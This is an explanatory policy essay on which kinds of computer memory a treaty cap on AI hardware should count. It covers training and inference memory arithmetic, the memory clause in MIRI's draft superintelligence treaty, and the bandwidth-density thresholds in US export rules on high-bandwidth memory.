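# Which kinds of memory a cap on AI computing hardware should count

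## The kinds of memory in an AI computer and what each one limits

An AI computer consists mainly of processors, which do arithmetic, and memory, which holds the numbers the processors work on. Some proposed international agreements on AI would limit both, with one ceiling in operations per second and another in gigabytes. Since December 2024, US export rules have restricted sales to China of one kind of memory, high-bandwidth memory. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026) describes the gaps in this policy in detail.

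A cap in gigabytes means little unless it specifies which memory counts. NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips, lists 20.7 terabytes (TB, thousands of gigabytes) of high-bandwidth memory for the 72 accelerators, the chips that do AI arithmetic in bulk, in one rack of its Vera Rubin NVL72 system. The same rack has up to 54 TB of low-power memory beside its 36 general-purpose processors (CPUs). An inspector could justify recording either about 21 TB or about 75 TB. The right count is even less clear for the Groq 3 LPX, a rack that NVIDIA sells alongside the NVL72 for fast text generation. It has no high-bandwidth memory, but it has 128 gigabytes (GB) of memory inside the chips themselves and 12 TB of ordinary server memory.

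Each kind of memory has a capacity, which is how much data it holds in GB, and a bandwidth, which is how much data it can deliver each second in GB/s or TB/s. Roughly, capacity limits how large a model can fit and bandwidth limits how fast the model can answer, though both relationships need further explanation.

### From the processor outward

Chipmakers build SRAM into the processor die, using the same kind of transistors that do the arithmetic. An SRAM cell normally takes six transistors to store one bit, while DRAM, the ordinary kind of working memory, takes one transistor and a capacitor. So SRAM is extremely fast but uses a lot of silicon per bit. A Groq 3 chip has half a gigabyte of it. Cerebras, which makes a single processor out of an entire silicon wafer, gets 44 GB, according to ServeTheHome's *Cerebras Intros Faster WSE-3 Turbo Processor and First Rack-Scale CS-4 System* (2026).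 The owner cannot add more SRAM to a chip, but the maker can speed it up without changing the capacity. For the WSE-3 Turbo, Cerebras kept the same wafer and doubled the clock speed, which SemiAnalysis points out doubled the memory bandwidth and left the capacity at 44 GB.

Ordinary server processors also have SRAM, which they use as cache. StorageReview's *AMD 6th Gen EPYC Venice* (2026) reports that AMD's newest, Venice, has up to a gigabyte of it. That is twice as much as a Groq 3 chip has.

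High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of DRAM dies stacked on a logic die, with vertical connections running through the stack. A packaging plant sets several stacks against the edges of the processor on a shared base called an interposer. Each stack has more than a thousand wires to the processor, and Patel, Xie and Bennett (2025), in *Scaling the Memory Wall*, explain that the interposer is needed because a circuit board cannot route wires that densely. Customs officers can control HBM separately from processors because it leaves its own factory as a separate part and is joined to the processor only at packaging. Patel and colleagues also reported that buyers in China were desoldering stacks from finished packages to reuse them.

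GDDR is DRAM that board makers solder around a graphics processor (GPU), outside its package. It differs from HBM mostly in width, meaning the number of data connections. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, by Google engineers Ma and Patterson (2026), lists 2,048 connections per stack for HBM4, the current generation, and eight stacks for NVIDIA's Rubin GPU, for a total of 16,384. Rubin's bandwidth is 19.2 TB/s, or about 9 gigabits per second per connection. The server edition of the RTX PRO 6000, a GDDR card, has 512 connections and a bandwidth of 1,597 GB/s, according to NVIDIA's datasheet (2025), or about 25 gigabits per second per connection. Rubin has more total bandwidth because it has 32 times as many connections, even though each one is slower.

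LPDDR is low-power DRAM used in phones and laptops, and now also on AI cards. One advantage is that companies using it do not have to compete for scarce HBM or advanced packaging, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel details long-awaited Crescent Island AI GPU at Computex* (2026). Intel's own Crescent Island card has 160 GB, but ServeTheHome's *Intel Crescent Island 160GB to 480GB LPDDR5X AI GPU at Hot Chips* (2026) reports that other board makers can fit up to 480 GB around the same chip. The chip's model number therefore does not determine how much memory such a product has. LPDDR chips used to be soldered in place, but AMD will put them on small modules that a technician can swap, in a format called SOCAMM2.

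Host memory is the DRAM that serves a server's CPU. It is usually DDR5 on plug-in modules, so the owner can change both its size and its speed. AMD's Venice CPU, for example, has 16 memory channels, each eight bytes wide. Its memory bandwidth is about 1.0 TB/s with standard modules, which make 8,000 million transfers a second, and rises to the 1.6 TB/s that AMD advertises with the fastest modules, which make 12,800 million.

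The processor can also reach memory farther away over CXL, a standard link that runs on the same connections as expansion cards. The link limits how fast this memory can deliver data, however much of it is attached. Sixteen lanes of CXL 3.1, the version that Venice supports, run at 64 gigabits per second each and carry 128 GB/s in each direction. The last kind is flash, the storage in solid-state drives. Unlike DRAM, it keeps its contents without power, wears out with repeated writing, and delivers data in blocks of thousands of bytes after a delay of microseconds or more.

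The table gives a current example of each kind of memory. Some figures are per chip, others per card or per processor socket, so they compare products as people buy them.

| Kind | Example | Capacity | Bandwidth | Can it change after sale? | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRAM | Groq 3 chip | 0.5 GB | 150 TB/s | No, it is part of the die | NVIDIA |
| SRAM | Cerebras WSE-3 Turbo wafer | 44 GB | 43,200 TB/s | No | ServeTheHome |
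| HBM | Rubin GPU | 288 GB | 19.2 TB/s | Inside the package; removable by desoldering | NVIDIA |
| GDDR | RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell, workstation edition | 96 GB | 1.8 TB/s | Soldered to the board; a job for a workshop | NVIDIA |
| LPDDR | Qualcomm AI200 card | 768 GB | 7.4 TB/s | Depends on the product: soldered chips or modules | Qualcomm |
| DDR host memory | AMD Venice CPU in AMD's Helios rack | 1,000 GB | up to 1.6 TB/s | Yes, plug-in modules | StorageReview |
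| Memory over CXL | 16 lanes of a Venice CPU | Whatever the owner attaches | 0.13 TB/s each way | Yes | StorageReview (lane speed) |
| Flash | Typical data-centre card | 4,096 GB | 0.004 TB/s | Yes | Ma and Patterson |

Qualcomm's *AI200* page lists LPDDR bandwidth of 0.414 petabytes per second for a rack of 56 cards, which works out to 7.4 TB/s per card.

### What training puts in memory

A model is a long list of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. A machine has to hold the weights to run the model, and several more numbers for every weight to train it. *ZeRO* (Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues at Microsoft, 2019) gives the standard account of how many more.

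They consider mixed-precision training, in which the accelerator does most of its arithmetic on 16-bit numbers (two bytes each) and keeps the delicate bookkeeping in 32-bit numbers (four bytes). At each step the machine works out a gradient for every weight, meaning how a small change in that weight would alter the model's error. Adam, a widely used optimizer, does not apply the gradient directly. It keeps a running average of past gradients (the momentum) and another of their squares (the variance), and it sets the size of each adjustment from the two. Because the adjustments are tiny, and 16-bit numbers would round many of them away, the optimizer makes them on a separate 32-bit copy of the weights. So for each parameter the machine holds:

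- the 16-bit weight, 2 bytes
- its gradient, 2 bytes
- the 32-bit copy of the weight, 4 bytes
- the momentum, 4 bytes
- the variance, 4 bytes

Training therefore takes at least 16 bytes per parameter. GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, takes 3 GB to store and at least 24 GB to train. A machine with 1,280 GB, one of the proposed limits, can hold the training state of a model with 1,280 ÷ 16 = 80 billion parameters. The same machine could run a model with 1,280 billion parameters if each were stored in one byte. Training a model thus uses about sixteen times as much of a gigabyte limit as running one of the same size.

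The 80 billion figure is a rule of thumb and can be too high or too low. It leaves out the activations, the intermediate results that the machine saves on the way through the model and needs again to compute gradients. For GPT-2, with texts of about a thousand tokens (word fragments) in batches of 32, Rajbhandari and colleagues put these at 60 GB, more than twice the training state. Discarding most of them and recomputing them later cuts that to about 8 GB but adds a third more computation. Temporary buffers take several gigabytes more, and in extreme cases the team ran out of usable memory with over 30% of it still free, because the free memory was split into pieces too small to use.

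Some optimizers use less memory than Adam because they keep coarser statistics, and training software can reduce the accelerator memory needed by storing part of the state in host memory. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses the conventional figure of 16 bytes.

The sum also assumes that the machine keeps only one copy of the training state. In the simplest way of spreading training over many accelerators, each takes a different slice of the data and holds the whole training state, so eight accelerators store it eight times. ZeRO is software that splits the state among them. With it, a trillion parameters need 16 TB in total, or 16 GB on each of 1,024 GPUs, which fitted easily on the 32 GB chips of 2019. Software like this makes a cluster's total memory a meaningful quantity to limit. The ZeRO paper does not report training such a model. It estimates that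 the arithmetic could take more than a year on those chips, so a model can fit within a memory limit and still take too long to train.

### What running a model puts in memory, and how fast it can go

A language model writes one token at a time. Besides the weights, the machine stores a KV cache, a record of the text so far that it reads to produce each new token. For every token, the cache holds two lists of numbers, called keys and values, in each layer of the model. In a 70-billion-parameter model with 80 layers, where each list has 1,024 numbers of two bytes each, every token adds 2 × 80 × 1,024 × 2 bytes, or about 0.33 MB. A conversation of 100,000 tokens therefore takes up about 33 GB, and each additional user needs a separate cache.

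To produce one token the accelerator has to read the weights and that user's entire KV cache out of memory, as Patel and colleagues describe. It cannot finish the token before the data has arrived. If the memory delivers B bytes per second, and one token requires W bytes of weights and K bytes of cache, then each token takes at least (W + K) ÷ B seconds, and

tokens per second ≤ B ÷ (W + K).

The next table shows this calculation for a single user of the 70-billion-parameter model, with its weights stored at one byte each (70 GB). The cache is small enough to ignore in the short conversation.

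| Memory | Bandwidth | Ceiling, short conversation | Ceiling, 100,000 tokens of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM on one Rubin GPU | 19,200 GB/s | 274 tokens per second | 187 |
| GDDR on one RTX PRO 6000 | 1,792 GB/s | 26 | Does not fit; 35 on two cards |
| Host memory of one Venice CPU, with the CPU doing the arithmetic | 1,600 GB/s | 23 | 16 |

People read at perhaps five to ten tokens a second, so all three machines could in principle keep up with a reader. The long conversation needs 103 GB, but the GDDR card has only 96, so its capacity is a limit before its bandwidth is. Adding a second card provides enough memory and also increases bandwidth, because the two cards each read half of the model simultaneously. Eleven such cards would in theory match the bandwidth of one Rubin, but they lose time passing results to one another. Ma and Patterson argue that this delay matters more in running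 a model than the bandwidth between chips does.

The token rate in the host-memory row is much lower if a GPU does the arithmetic and fetches the weights from the CPU's memory. AMD tried this with a 30-billion-parameter model, and StorageReview reports that the link between the GPU and CPU ran at 89% to 95% of its maximum, while the host memory ran at less than 10% of its maximum. A link of that generation moves at most 64 GB/s, so the 70 GB model would produce less than one token per second, compared with 23 when the CPU works alone.

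Arithmetic speed hardly affects this limit. Each weight takes about two operations per token, so the model needs 140 billion operations per token. A Rubin GPU performs 4,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, enough for about 28,000 tokens a second, or about a hundred times what its memory allows for one user. Companies use this spare capacity by serving many people at once, because a single pass through the weights can produce a token for each of them. The memory limit therefore applies to speed per user, and a machine's total output can be far higher.

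Newer models also loosen this limit. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many specialised blocks, so the machine stores all the weights but reads only a fraction of them per token. ServeTheHome reproduces Intel's comparison of Llama 2 70B, a conventional model from 2023, with Kimi K2, a mixture-of-experts model with a trillion parameters. The weights to hold grew about sevenfold, while the bytes to read per token fell about fourfold. If Llama's 70 billion weights take two bytes each, or 140 GB in all, Kimi K2 needs roughly 1 TB of storage and 35 GB of reads per token. Host memory delivering 1.6 TB/s would then allow up to 46 tokens per second, though a real server would fall well short of that. Even so, it may now be possible to run a trillion-parameter model from memory that an HBM-only rule would ignore. Intel has an interest in the comparison because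 it is selling a card with large and fairly slow memory, but the direction of the change follows from how these models work.

For the fastest memory, the bandwidth bound is too loose to predict actual speed. A Groq 3 chip can read through its half gigabyte of SRAM 300,000 times a second, so a model held entirely in such chips has a ceiling of at least 300,000 tokens per second. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX Enters Full Production* reports a measured speed of 3,401 tokens per second on a model of 31 billion parameters with 100,000 tokens of text. That is about four times the speed of the nearest rival but only around 1% of the ceiling. Something other than SRAM bandwidth must be limiting the speed, probably the time that chips spend waiting for one another. Halving the permitted bandwidth would roughly halve an HBM machine's speed for one user but might barely slow an SRAM machine.

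### Where the kinds overlap

In the first table, SRAM is nearly a separate class of hardware, but the four kinds of DRAM are less clearly divided. Dividing each example's bandwidth by its capacity gives the number of times per second the processor can read its entire memory, which is also the maximum tokens per second for a conventional model that fills the memory. This rate is 300,000 for the Groq chip's SRAM, 67 for Rubin's HBM, 19 for the GDDR card, about 10 for the LPDDR card and 1.6 for the DDR host memory. SRAM's rate is several thousand times that of HBM, while the rate for each kind of DRAM is less than ten times that of the next slower kind.

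Those steps also change from year to year. NVIDIA's Volta V100 had four stacks of HBM2, a generation Ma and Patterson date to 2016, and together they could deliver at most 1,228 GB/s. A GDDR card now exceeds that, as does the host memory of a single Venice CPU. A rule that counted only HBM, because it is fast, would include the V100's memory but miss both of these faster memories.

Bandwidth varies as much within one kind of memory as between kinds. Qualcomm's AI200 and Intel's Crescent Island both use LPDDR5X. The AI200 reaches 7.4 TB/s, close to the 8 TB/s that Patel and colleagues give for NVIDIA's HBM-based GB200. Intel did not give Crescent Island's bandwidth in its Hot Chips talk. Tom's Hardware estimates 684 GB/s, and a reader commenting there cites leaks and a 2025 Intel presentation that put it at up to 1.5 TB/s. Even at the higher figure, the AI200 has nearly five times the bandwidth,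 because Qualcomm gave its card far more total memory bus width.

Some new designs do not fit neatly into any of these categories. Qualcomm's *AI250* has the same 768 GB per card as the AI200 and an "effective" bandwidth of 133 TB/s, nearly seven times that of Rubin. It seems to belong to a family of designs that put arithmetic circuits in or beside the memory dies so that less data has to travel. Existing terms, including "effective", do not make clear whether such memory is "on the processor" or the processor is on the memory.

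Flash is also moving closer to the processor. SanDisk has proposed stacking flash dies the way memory makers stack HBM, and Ma and Patterson put one such stack at 512 GB with a read speed of 1.6 TB/s, ten times the capacity of an HBM4 stack at the same bandwidth. They think it suits weights, which do not change while a model is in use, but rule it out for the KV cache, because constant rewriting would wear it out. In *Exploring High-Bandwidth Flash for Modern LLM Inference*, Son, Park and colleagues (2026) analysed systems that use high-bandwidth flash as a main GPU memory for both reading and writing. They found it would let a model run on fewer GPUs and serve more users at once, provided that it matches HBM's read speed and its endurance improves a great deal. Eight 512 GB stacks around one processor would hold 4 TB of weights, but a treaty that defined memory as DRAM would not count that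 capacity.

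## Deciding what the cap is meant to prevent

A DRAM-only rule would miss 4 TB of flash. That matters more if the cap is meant to limit running models than if it is meant to limit training them, because flash could be useful for running a model but training would wear it out. Most other choices about which memory to count also depend on what the cap is meant to prevent.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) caution in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, that inspectors may be able to verify a technical rule completely even though the rule does not address the concern behind it. For example, an inspector might correctly confirm that a site has no HBM while the site trains a prohibited model on a room full of GDDR cards.

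A memory rule could have at least three purposes: limiting the size of the model that an unmonitored site can train, limiting how much AI a site can run, and tracking hardware from the factory onwards.

### Limiting the model that a hidden site can train

Conventional training takes at least 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so a limit in gigabytes is in effect a limit on the size of model that can be trained. Capacity matters more than bandwidth for training. Slow memory holds back training less than it holds back a chatbot serving one user, because the chatbot reads the weights to produce each token, while training reads them for a batch of thousands of tokens and spends far longer on arithmetic per read.

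A cap on training should therefore count the memory near the accelerator by capacity, whatever its type. GDDR or LPDDR beside a chip can hold the same training state as HBM. SRAM adds very little, since even the 44 GB on a Cerebras wafer would hold the training state of fewer than 3 billion parameters. Host memory is the hardest to classify, because the slowdown from keeping part of the state there depends on the software and on the link to the accelerator.

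### Limiting how much AI a site can run

For running models, bandwidth matters at least as much as capacity. Take a server with eight of AMD's MI325X accelerators. AMD lists 256 GB of HBM and a bandwidth of 6 TB/s for each chip, so the server has 2,048 GB and 48 TB/s. Suppose it runs a 70-billion-parameter model that takes up 70 GB, for users whose long conversations each need 33 GB of KV cache. The number of conversations that fit at once is

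(2,048 − 70) ÷ 33 ≈ 60.

To give each of the 60 users one more token, the accelerators have to read nearly the whole memory, which takes 2,048 ÷ 48,000 = 0.043 seconds. So each user gets at most 23 tokens per second, and the server produces at most about 1,400 tokens per second across all users.

Halving the server's memory capacity would leave room for only 29 conversations, but each could run twice as fast, so the total amount of text produced would hardly change. Halving the memory bandwidth would halve that total. For long conversations, then, capacity limits how many users a site can serve at once, and bandwidth limits how much text it can produce.

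Owners can also get around a limit in gigabytes more easily when running a model than when training one, because they can store the weights in fewer bits. AMD claims in its data sheet that a single MI325X can "contain and process" a model with a trillion parameters. The chip's 256 GB would leave about two bits for each parameter, which is extreme compression. All eight chips together could hold the same model at two bytes per parameter.

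A cap on running AI therefore needs to limit memory bandwidth (in GB/s) as well as capacity (in GB), and it has to count more kinds of memory than a cap on training. It would have to include SRAM, which adds little capacity but a lot of bandwidth. It would also have to include the host memory from which a CPU can run a large model, which would bring many ordinary servers under the cap.

A drafter also cannot rely on what a chip's maker designed it for. *The H20 Problem*, by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, describes NVIDIA's H20 as a chip optimised for running models. It also reports that the Chinese company Tencent had installed H20s in a facility used to train a large model.

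The main example of a memory limit is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Its stated purpose is to prevent training, and it deliberately doesn't limit how much AI people run. Scher and colleagues want training to stop before anyone produces a model that would be dangerous to run. Governments would then have to control running as well, and Scher and colleagues expect that to need more invasive measures. This explains why the draft limits memory capacity (in gigabytes) but not memory bandwidth (in GB/s).

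### Tracking hardware from the factory

For tracking, it is best to count components that pass through only a few factories on their way into AI machines. HBM fits well because only three firms make it (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron), according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), and inspectors can count the stacks before packaging. The processors also come from few places. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) puts the number of fabrication plants needed for AI chips at fewer than 20.

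Other kinds of DRAM are less useful to count. GDDR goes into games consoles, LPDDR into phones and DDR into almost every server, so counting the chips as they leave the factory would reveal little about AI. SRAM does not need its own count, because counting the processor dies also counts the SRAM on them. Capacity and bandwidth hardly matter for this purpose, as long as inspectors can identify and track each part.

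The main weakness of tracking only HBM is that it misses accelerators that have none, such as Qualcomm's LPDDR cards and the Groq 3. Scher and colleagues avoid this by tracking logic chips as well as HBM, and then packaging, testing and assembly. Tracking new production also doesn't find hardware that people already own, so Koopmanschap and Barten treat the search for existing chips as a separate problem.

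The draft treaty names high-bandwidth memory in its article on production and uses the broader phrase "accelerator memory" to decide which clusters need monitoring. Both choices are sensible because the terms serve different purposes, but a reader could easily assume that they mean the same thing.

### How the MIRI draft came to include memory

Scher and his co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that argues for halting the development of superhuman AI. Their draft would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations, about a third of the number used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. To enforce the ban, it would require every "covered chip cluster" to be in a declared facility open to inspection, though smaller sets of chips could be kept outside these facilities.

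The draft originally defined such a cluster by compute alone, as AI chips with "aggregate effective computing capacity greater than 16 H100-equivalents". *Article II* on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* still has this wording. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers total more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they work together over a network.

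The figure of 16 is based on how long a prohibited run would take. At 8-bit precision and half of their maximum speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second and would take two years to reach 10²⁴ operations. Scher and colleagues also wanted a limit that few individuals would exceed, and 16 H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025. The reporting rule in US Executive Order 14110, in force from 2023 to early 2025, started at 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s. That rule had no memory limit either. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, found that every earlier reporting threshold for clusters, proposed or enacted, was based on compute alone.

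The two-year estimate assumes a single site. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (April 2026) acknowledges that someone could divide a run among many small sites connected by ordinary internet links. Each site would train its own copy of the model on different data, and the sites would periodically exchange and average their changes. The draft already prohibited this, because it treats chips that work together as one cluster. But an inspector who found one small site would have trouble proving that it belonged to a network, and its owner could deny it.

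A memory limit helps because adding sites does not allow a larger model when each site holds a complete copy. Ten sites can perform ten times as many operations as one, but the model must still fit in the memory of a single site. An inspector can also check one site's memory capacity without knowing whether any others exist.

MIRI therefore added "or accelerator memory" to the definition, which now covers "aggregate effective computing capacity or accelerator memory greater than 16 H100-equivalents". Because the draft defines an H100-equivalent as a unit of speed, the memory clause would make no sense without a further sentence, which gives the memory of 16 H100 chips as 1,280 GB, or 80 GB each.

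Although MIRI did not derive the 1,280 GB figure from the training ban, the two fit together well. The limit leaves room to train 80 billion parameters. The usual estimate of training operations, which Rahman also uses, is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. A common rule of thumb for getting the best model out of a given amount of compute is 20 tokens per parameter. This gives

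6 × 80 billion × 1,600 billion ≈ 7.7 × 10²³ operations,

just under the 10²⁴ ceiling. Anyone who wanted to go far beyond the ceiling would have to put the extra compute into a model that is too small to make good use of it, or split the model between sites and lose efficiency in a different way.

MIRI announced that, in its simulation, the change nearly doubled the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and required five times as many sites. Rahman's full paper, a month later, gave a cost increase of about 50%. Parshall (2026) adapted the same simulator in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, a Canary Institute paper on finding hidden sites through their electricity use, and found that the effect depends on the size of the training run. The memory limit made little difference to the number of small sites needed for a run ten times over the ban's threshold,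 but more than doubled it for a run a hundred times over. The simulator extrapolates from much smaller experiments, so these ratios are rough. Rahman expects the memory limit to make evasion more expensive and harder to hide, but not impossible.

In MIRI's notes on the definitions, Scher and colleagues write that HBM and other chip characteristics are important in training but matter less overall than operations per second. That is reasonable for a single large cluster, where compute determines how long a run takes. Memory becomes important when many small sites cooperate, because an evader can get around the compute part of the limit just by adding sites, but not the memory part.

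### A server that passes one limit and fails the other

The amendment changes where an owner can keep the eight-chip MI325X server. Each chip performs 1,307.4 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so the server performs 10,459 trillion, or about 10.6 H100-equivalents, which is well within the compute limit of 16. Its 2,048 GB of HBM can hold the training state of 128 billion parameters and is 60% over the memory limit. The owner could keep this server anywhere under the original definition but has to put it in a declared facility under the amended one.

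AMD also advertises double this speed for models with "sparsity", in which the chip skips some weights that are zero. At that speed the server would count as 21 H100-equivalents and exceed both limits. The draft rules this out by measuring only non-sparse operations. It has no comparable rule for memory, where small differences can also matter. Five MI325X chips have exactly 1,280 GB, which equals the limit but is not "greater than" it, so an owner could keep five without registering them. But AMD's brochure for the whole product family lists the chip at 257 GB, apparently a misprint, and by that figure five chips would be 5 GB over the limit.

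Whether a chip reaches the memory limit or the compute limit first depends on how much memory it has relative to its speed. The H100 has 80 GB per H100-equivalent by definition, and the MI325X has 194. NVIDIA's newer Rubin has only 71, because its speed has grown more than its memory. Four Rubins, at 16.2 H100-equivalents, exceed the compute limit, but their 1,152 GB is within the memory limit. So the amendment mostly affects chips with a lot of memory relative to their speed, including older ones.

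Rahman expects the amendment to place little burden on others, and gives servers with 640 GB, the capacity of an eight-chip H100 server, as an example of machines well below the limit. But a server with eight of AMD's older MI300X chips has 1,536 GB at the same speed as the MI325X, so a company that owned even one would have to register it.

### Three readings of the same limit

The draft does not define "accelerator memory". MIRI's announcement describes the limit as 1,280 GB of "high-bandwidth memory" (HBM). Rahman's paper also specifies HBM, and states that rendering farms with GDDR cards fall below the threshold. The same passage says registration begins at 4,000 GB of HBM, which contradicts the limit the paper recommends. Parshall describes the limit as one on VRAM and adds that there is "no restriction on CPU RAM". VRAM is the everyday name for the memory on a graphics card, whether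 GDDR or HBM.

The treaty's own phrase could be broader than either of these, and at its widest might include any memory an accelerator can use, even memory attached to a CPU. The table shows how many gigabytes each reading would count for several machines. It leaves out the compute limit, which might cover some of these machines anyway.

| Machine | HBM only (MIRI's announcement) | VRAM, with CPU memory free (Parshall) | Any memory the accelerators can use |
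|---|---|---|---|
| Eight AMD MI325X | 2,048: register | 2,048: register | At least 2,048: register |
| Fourteen RTX PRO 6000 cards (GDDR) | 0: exempt | 1,344: register | At least 1,344: register |
| Two Qualcomm AI200 cards (LPDDR) | 0: exempt | 1,536: register, if VRAM includes LPDDR | At least 1,536: register |
| Twelve AMD MI300A | 1,536: register | Unclear | 1,536: register |
| One Vera CPU with two Rubin GPUs | 576: exempt | 576: exempt | Up to 2,076: register |
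| One Groq 3 LPX rack | 0: exempt | At most 128: exempt | About 12,100: register |

Only the MI325X server clearly has the same status under every reading. The GDDR and LPDDR cards change status between the HBM and VRAM readings. The last two machines change status only if memory attached to a CPU counts. The table omits a full Vera Rubin NVL72 rack because its 20.7 TB of HBM puts it over the limit on every reading. The rack must be registered regardless, and the choice of reading affects only the figure entered in the register.

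The MI300A is difficult for a different reason. It combines 24 CPU cores and a GPU in one package, and both use the same 128 GB of HBM. Twelve of them amount to 11.9 H100-equivalents, so the compute limit alone does not determine whether the cap covers them. If CPU memory is exempt, the owner could argue that all 1,536 GB belongs to the CPUs. Parshall's wording allows that argument, but it should fail under a cap on training, because the GPUs can fill this memory with training state even if the CPUs can also use it.

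The draft's figure of 1,280 GB for 16 H100s is evidence against the widest reading, because it counts only the 80 GB of HBM in each chip's package and leaves out the host memory of the servers around them. The figure doesn't help in choosing between HBM and VRAM, because on an H100 they are the same memory. The draft's definition of "AI chips" favours VRAM, because it covers GPUs in general and may extend to hardware that wasn't designed for AI but can be repurposed by its owners. A GDDR graphics card fits that description, and the natural name for its memory would be accelerator memory.

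MIRI's announcement is good evidence of what the institute intended, but it would matter less once states had signed the text. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, interpreters start from the ordinary meaning of the words in context and use drafting history mainly to confirm that meaning or resolve an ambiguity. The draft's technical body could amend the definition later, but until then two governments could read it differently in good faith and arrive at different lists of declared sites.

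For a cap on training, counting all VRAM fits the purpose better than counting only HBM, because a model's training state takes up the same number of gigabytes in any kind of memory. The argument for counting only HBM is mainly practical. Doing so would spare rendering farms and other owners of graphics cards from registering, and it would use the same term as the production controls. How much exempting GDDR and LPDDR would weaken a treaty depends on how well machines with those kinds of memory can train large models.

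## Counting only stacked high-bandwidth memory

One practical reason to count only HBM is that few companies other than AI chipmakers want it. AI Frontiers reports that every major maker of AI chips uses it, including Huawei, and *Export Controls and HBM*, by the analyst Ray Wang, also names Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Tesla. The first product with HBM was an AMD gaming GPU in 2015, and some supercomputer processors use it now, but demand before the AI boom was so weak that Samsung dissolved its HBM team in 2019. An HBM-only rule would therefore cover most leading AI chips and affect almost no one else, but it would miss AI chips that don't use HBM.

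Supply is also concentrated, with three main makers accounting for 97% of HBM wafer production, according to AI Frontiers. Their share may fall. Patel and colleagues expected China's leading DRAM maker, CXMT, to match Micron, one of the three, in capacity for the key manufacturing step by the end of 2025. If China signed the treaty, inspectors would have only a few more factories to visit, but if it didn't, they would miss a growing part of the supply.

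The key step in making HBM is forming the stack's vertical connections, called through-silicon vias (TSVs). A factory that converts from ordinary DRAM to HBM mainly has to add TSV tools, and the industry now states HBM capacity in terms of TSVs. Inspectors could therefore count these tools, estimate the most stacks a factory could make, and compare that with what it declares. They could also check packaging, where HBM is joined to processors. Wang estimated in late 2024 that the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC had about 90% of the world's capacity for the main process used.

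A treaty has to state whether inspectors count stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) or the individual dies in them. AI Frontiers estimates that China could make about seven million HBM "dies" in 2026, enough for 600,000 AI chips with eight stacks each if 70% of the finished chips work. That total is correct only if "dies" means whole stacks (7 million × 0.7 ÷ 8 ≈ 610,000). Seven million single dies, stacked eight high, would be enough for fewer than 80,000 chips.

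Counting stacks by eye can overstate a chip's memory. NVIDIA's H100 package has six positions for stacks, but only five hold functioning memory. An inspector who counted six stacks of 16 GB would record 96 GB for a chip that has 80 GB.

### How US export law defines HBM

The most developed legal definition of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), an export-control rule from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. The rule added entry 3A090.c to the control list, covering HBM with a "memory bandwidth density" greater than 2 GB/s per square millimetre. Exporters need a licence to send such memory to China, Macau or other places under a US arms embargo, and the bureau normally refuses if the buyer has its headquarters there. South Korean companies must comply because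 they make their HBM with American equipment.

The entry covers "high bandwidth memory", and a technical note extends that term to any DRAM chip above the density threshold, whether or not the chip follows the HBM standards of JEDEC, the industry body for memory standards. A company therefore can't avoid the entry by relabeling a chip or departing from the standards.

The calculation is simple:

memory bandwidth density = bandwidth of the stack or package (GB/s) ÷ its area (mm²).

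If the stack is in its own package, the exporter has to use the package's bandwidth and area. The table uses typical dimensions for each kind of memory.

| Memory | Bandwidth | Approximate area | Density (GB/s per mm²) | Under the US rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-generation HBM stack | 128 GB/s | 40 mm² | 3.2 | Controlled; may qualify for an exception |
| HBM2 stack, 2.0 gigabits per second per connection | 256 GB/s | 92 mm² | 2.8 | Controlled; may qualify for an exception |
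| HBM2 stack, 2.4 gigabits per second per connection | 307 GB/s | 92 mm² | 3.34 | Controlled; just too dense for the exception |
| HBM3E stack, as in NVIDIA's GB200 | 1,000 GB/s | 110 mm² | 9.1 | Controlled |
| GDDR7 chip, 28 gigabits per second per connection | 112 GB/s | 168 mm² | 0.67 | Outside the entry |
| LPDDR5X chip with 64 connections | 68 GB/s | 174 mm² | 0.39 | Outside the entry |

The area of an HBM3E stack is the least certain figure, but it hardly matters, because the stack would have to cover 500 mm² to fall to the threshold. GDDR7 is well below the threshold. Even at 48 gigabits per second per connection, the fastest speed its standard provides for, a GDDR7 chip in the same package would reach only 1.1.

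The first row shows why the bureau chose density instead of bandwidth. First-generation HBM has half the bandwidth of slow HBM2 but less than half the area, so its density is higher. The bureau wanted to prevent chip designers from getting around a limit on bandwidth per stack by using more, smaller stacks. It reported that every HBM stack in production in 2024 had a density above 2.

The second threshold, 3.3, is the upper limit for a licence exception. *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes 3.3 as the point where countrywide controls begin, but they begin at 2. CSIS also reports that officials meant to let HBM2 through under strict conditions. By my table's dimensions, the slower HBM2 qualifies for the exception, and the faster HBM2 exceeds the limit by about 1%. One extra square millimetre of area, or slightly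 more, would bring the faster version within the limit. The Next Platform's *US Curbs HBM Exports To China* points out that the areas behind the bureau's figure are unknown.

The result also depends on which bandwidth the exporter uses. The same rule requires exporters to use the maker's highest advertised speed for processors, but has no such requirement for memory. NVIDIA ran the V100's HBM2 at about 225 GB/s per stack, well below the stacks' maximum, and at that speed their bandwidth density is only 2.4. A treaty should specify the maximum rated bandwidth, because an owner can slow memory down before an inspection and speed it up afterwards.

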